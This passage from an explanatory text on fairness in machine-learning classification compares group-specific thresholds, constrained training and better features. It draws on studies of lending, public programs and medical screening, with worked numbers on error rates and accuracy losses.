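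These cut-offs satisfy equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because the false positive rate is 10% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. No choice of cut-offs makes the scores as informative about group 0 as about group 1. To equalize both error rates, the lender has to deliberately make worse decisions about group 1 by choosing applicants partly at random. It makes the fewest errors, 53, by accepting a random 96% of the safer half of group 1 and a random 34% of the riskier half. Both groups then have a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 40%.

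Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed a lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding a serious default on any of their accounts. The table shows how much of the highest possible profit the lender would keep under each rule.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
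| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removed this difference and reduced profit by about 7%. Equalized odds reduced profit by almost three times as much, because it requires the lender to predict as poorly for every group as for the one whose defaults are hardest to predict.

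Because the lender bears these costs, it has a reason to improve its features. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

### Constrained training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn a fairness limit into a series of ordinary training problems. Their method solves

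min over models, max over λ ≥ 0: error + Σₖ λₖ × (disparityₖ − limitₖ)

Each λₖ is the penalty for exceeding one of the limits. The algorithm trains a model, raises the penalty for any limit the model exceeds, and retrains with the new penalties. After many rounds, it combines the models by picking one at random for each decision. The method works for demographic parity and equalized odds, but not for calibration.

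For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, the prices amount to a surcharge δ on accepting anyone from the group with the higher selection rate, and an equal discount for the other group. If a person has a probability p of repaying, accepting them costs 1 − p + δ on average and refusing them costs p. The best model therefore accepts people from the first group if

p > (1 + δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.55 for that group and 0.45 for the other. In this case, constrained training indirectly produces group-specific thresholds.

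The two approaches differ when the model cannot use group membership. Constrained training requires each person's group during training, but not when the model makes a decision. If 70% of the applicants with the same features belong to the first group, their average surcharge is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04, and all of them face a cut-off of 0.52. In effect, the model uses features as proxies for group membership when it sets the cut-off. This is why the model that Wilms and Heitz trained without the sensitive attribute still applied roughly different cut-offs to the two groups. It also means that members of the disadvantaged group face a higher cut-off if their features are more typical of the other group.

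Many methods use a simpler form of constrained training, in which the developer sets one fixed price in advance and minimizes

prediction loss + λ × disparity

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such methods by what they penalize: differences between the groups' predictions, differences between the groups' representations inside the model, or any statistical dependence between predictions and group membership. It proposes a penalty based on a new measure of the difference between the groups' predictions. On four tabular datasets and one image dataset, this penalty consistently reduced gaps in selection rates and true positive rates while accuracy stayed competitive. The balance between fairness and accuracy was also less sensitive to the training settings than with earlier penalties.

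### Which approach loses less accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method of constrained training with group thresholds on four datasets, giving both access to group membership. Nearly every method they tested reduced disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy, but thresholds sometimes produced more errors than constrained training at a similar level of disparity.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that many comparisons of this kind have put threshold adjustment at a disadvantage. Researchers often applied thresholds to a weaker model than the one their own method used. They also usually required thresholds to equalize error rates exactly, while allowing other methods a small gap. Exact equality can require a lottery, as in the lending example, but allowing a small gap can make the lottery unnecessary.

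To make models comparable, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" them. For a model trained to be fair, they choose the group thresholds that maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 82% and an error-rate gap of 20 points, while model B, trained under a constraint, has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 5 points, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 81%, A has the better underlying scores, and with suitable thresholds A should be more accurate than B at a gap of 5 points.

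Cruz and Hardt ran 11 tests with 1,000 models each. The models came from 20 combinations of standard algorithms and fairness methods, each trained with 50 random settings. Five of the tests used US census surveys to predict outcomes such as income and health insurance coverage for four racial groups. Another five repeated these tasks with only two groups, and the last used a medical survey. The datasets contained between 49,000 and 2.3 million records.

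In each test, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and applied group thresholds to its scores. At every permitted error-rate gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models, within statistical error. Zemel and colleagues' prototype method achieved small gaps only with a steep loss of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues' version of constrained training did much better, but took at least ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

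In three of the five tests with four groups, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Two of these models used a method that removes the features' correlation with race, and the third used constrained training. A developer can therefore include such models among the candidates and still use thresholds to set the final balance between fairness and accuracy.

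A theorem by Hardt and colleagues explains why thresholds do so well. Let d be the largest difference between the share of people who score above some cut-off under the model and under the best possible score, within any group and outcome. Then the best thresholds on the model's scores satisfy equalized odds with

error ≤ lowest possible error under equalized odds + 2√2 × d

If d is 0.01, the developer loses at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy by adjusting the finished model instead of searching every possible fair model. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern methods for tabular data produce scores close enough to the best possible ones for this guarantee to matter.

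These results cover only equalized odds on tabular data, and thresholds may do worse on images or text. Choosing a threshold also required knowing each person's race, so the results do not show which method is best for a lender that cannot use race. Every method received the same information about people, so the tests cannot show how thresholds compare with better features.

The earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that the best methods come close to the frontier on the Adult and COMPAS datasets applies to both approaches. One of those methods was the constrained training by Agarwal and colleagues, and the other was a form of post-processing. (The researchers trained and tested on the same records to remove sampling error, so a model will usually fall further short on new people.)

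More recent tests mostly support adjusting thresholds. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) work out which combinations of true and false positive rates each group's scores allow, then pick the best combination that meets several fairness limits at once. On COMPAS and census income data, their method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value together. It changed few of the original decisions and lost little more accuracy than necessary. These results are consistent with Chouldechova's, which rules out exact equality on all these measures but not small gaps. The 2026 experiments by Wilms and Heitz and by Matsui Smola and Smola, described earlier, also favored thresholds.

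### Small losses in public programs

The loss of accuracy from adjusting thresholds can be very small in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programs that can help only a limited number of people or projects.

| Program | Number selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
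| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing safety inspections, California | Limited by staffing | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | Students too old for their grade and others |
| Help for school fundraising projects, United States | 1,000 | Poorer and richer schools |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom the program reaches. Before any adjustment, recall in the Kansas program was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers chose the number of places for each group that would have equalized recall in past data, then applied those numbers to a later period.

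The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities. Precision, here the share of those selected who were in need, changed by no more than one percentage point in any program. Choosing a different model for each group did not improve on the adjustment. In Kansas, choosing models this way worked less well for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11% of the data, probably because there were too few of them to identify the best model reliably.

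Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the losses were small because resources were limited. When a program can help only the people at highest risk, those just below the cut-off need help almost as often as those just above it, so swapping some of them changes precision very little. The lending example is similar because the 40 extra applicants whom the lender accepts are near the cut-off.

They warn that the losses could be larger in programs with more places, or where the features predict much less well for one group. In the second case, the program would have to move one group's cut-off a long way and select many people who do not need help. Better features for that group would then be worth more than in these four programs.

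### Predicting with every feature

In 2018, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argued that a concern for fairness should change how people use a prediction, but not the prediction itself. For example, two colleges with the same applicants might have different goals. One wants as many of its students as possible to graduate, while the other also wants to reserve 40% of its places for a disadvantaged group. Within each group, both colleges want the applicants who are most likely to graduate, so both need the most accurate ranking they can get. They differ only in how many people they admit from each group. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) describes the general approach as making fairness part of the preferences of a social planner who uses the algorithm.

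On this view, a developer should train the model on every useful feature, including group membership, and pursue fairness through thresholds, because removing a feature can't improve the best possible ranking within a group. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of an employer that predicts performance from past sales and managers' ratings. If the ratings are informative only for men, a model without gender may use them for everyone, because they help with half the sample. A model that includes gender can ignore them for women. In another example, each past arrest adds less to the risk of missing a court date for Black defendants, who have more arrests on average. A model that includes race can give arrests the right weight for each group, which removes the difference between the groups' predicted risks.

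The argument depends on having enough data and recording the right outcome. Otherwise, extra features can make predictions worse, as earlier examples showed. The argument also assumes that whoever wants fairness controls the decisions, but a regulator that controls only the inputs does not.

### When thresholds fail

Adjusting thresholds can fail badly if the model has discarded useful information. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half of loan applicants would repay. Group 1 contains 90% of those who would repay, and group 0 contains 90% of those who would not. In both groups, a test correctly identifies 80% of those who would repay and 80% of those who would not. A model that minimizes errors accepts everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0 without using the test, and its error rate is 10%.

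A developer who has only these decisions and each person's group can equalize the groups' error rates only by accepting everyone, accepting no one or deciding at random, and each of these has an error rate of 50%. But using the test alone would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 20%.

If the model had instead produced a probability for each person, thresholds would have worked:

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
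|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Group 0 | 31% | 3% |

If the lender sets the cut-off at 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0, it accepts exactly those who pass. Developers should therefore adjust scores rather than finished decisions.

Adjusting the thresholds on a model's scores cannot recover information from a test that the model did not use. Woodworth and colleagues show that this can happen when a model is limited to a few features, because it may keep group membership and drop the test. The same could happen if a developer selects features only for accuracy and plans to correct the disparity afterward. Woodworth and colleagues propose limiting disparity during training on half of the data, then correcting what remains using the other half. Cruz and Hardt found no case of thresholds failing in this way among their 11,000 models, so such failures may be rare when developers use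 flexible models and keep most of the features.

Adjusting thresholds also takes no account of why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations with identical scores, outcomes and groups, which only someone who knows what the features mean can tell apart. In one, the score combines an applicant's driving record with a feature that reveals group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score is the applicant's income, which predicts repayment directly but differs between the groups. Adjusting thresholds would change the same decisions in both. In the first situation, a developer could get the same result by dropping the language column, without asking anyone's group. In the second, there is no such column, and equalizing the error rates requires treating people with the same income differently.

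### Who loses from group thresholds

Using different cut-offs on a calibrated score means treating people with the same risk differently. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of diabetes screening, where a single risk cut-off of 1.5% selects a larger share of Asian patients than of White patients. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to lower the cut-off to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients.

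Some people in both groups would be worse off. Under Coots and colleagues' valuation, with a screening cost of $100, an Asian patient with a 2.4% risk would lose an expected $68 by not being screened, and a White patient with a 1% risk would lose an expected $30 by being screened.

Equalizing false negative rates would have a similar effect. With a single cut-off, screening misses 1.7% of White patients and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who have diabetes. Cut-offs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%, partly by missing more Asian patients. Doctors can screen everyone who would benefit, so these losses are unnecessary. Better features would be more useful, because doctors could identify more accurately which patients have a risk above 1.5%.

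The choice is harder when resources are scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a program that gives people free rides to court in a city where Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget to prevent as many missed court dates as possible led to 730 more appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides led to 710 more appearances. Better predictions would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the price of the rides. The researchers do not consider either policy the only correct one.

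The law may rule out separate thresholds for each group, which is one reason US lenders look for less discriminatory models. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* described it as unclear whether an algorithm could lawfully take race into account at all, and noted that the Supreme Court allowed the use of race only to promote diversity in education. In 2023, the Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions too. A model trained under a fairness constraint does not need anyone's race to make a decision, but it may raise the same legal problem if it learns to rely on a close proxy for race.

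### Better features followed by thresholds

Thresholds can only separate people whom the features already distinguish. In the lending example, the 40 applicants in group 0 with a 45% chance of repaying look identical, so the lender has to accept all of them, refuse all of them or choose among them at random.

Suppose the lender adds bank-account data, which divide these 40 people into three sets. Twenty have a 70% chance of repaying, ten have a 40% chance, and the other ten would all default. Assume the new data add no information about the other applicants. The table compares the four options, listing group 1's rate before group 0's.

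| | False negative rates | False positive rates | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old features, one cut-off | 10% / 55% | 10% / 3% | 34 |
| Old features, group cut-offs | 10% / 10% | 10% / 40% | 38 |
| New features, one cut-off | 10% / 20% | 10% / 13% | 26 |
| New features, group cut-offs | 10% / 10% | 10% / 23% | 28 |

The new features alone reduce both the number of errors and the gap in false negative rates, but leave a gap of 10 percentage points. Adjusting the thresholds alone closes the gap but adds errors. Doing both closes the gap with 28 errors, fewer than the 34 the lender originally made without any fairness rule. With the new features, equal opportunity adds 2 errors to the 26 the lender could make by ignoring it, down from 4 added errors with the original features.

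The benefit is larger for equalized odds. To meet it, the lender makes 53 errors with the old features but about 33 with the new ones, because it doesn't have to worsen its decisions about group 1 as much.

These gains depend on the new data being informative about group 0, since better predictions for group 1 alone would have widened the gap.

Developers can use the same idea to compare two sets of features. They train the best model they can on each set, adjust both models' thresholds to the same permitted gap, and compare accuracy. Otherwise, one set may look fairer only because its model sits at a different point on the frontier. A lender that cannot use group thresholds in its decisions could still run this test if its research data include group membership.

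The table summarizes what each approach can fix, what it requires and what it costs.

| Approach | What it can fix | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or better measurements | Error-rate gaps due to missing or unreliable information | A measurement that is informative about the group with worse predictions | Money, time and privacy; selection-rate gaps may widen |
| Selecting or recoding columns | Gaps due to an overly simple model or a harmful proxy | Judgment about which features are acceptable, and enough data to test the result | Accuracy, if useful information goes too |
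| Fair representation learning | Selection-rate gaps in models that other people build | Group membership in the training data, and later applicants who resemble the people in it | Information about the outcome; guarantees are often loose |
| Constrained training | A chosen gap, when decisions cannot use group membership | Group membership in the training data, and control over training | Accuracy, unless the old model was inside the frontier; longer training |
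| Group thresholds | A chosen gap in a finished model | Informative scores, each person's group at the time of decision, and legal permission | Usually some accuracy; different treatment of people with the same risk |
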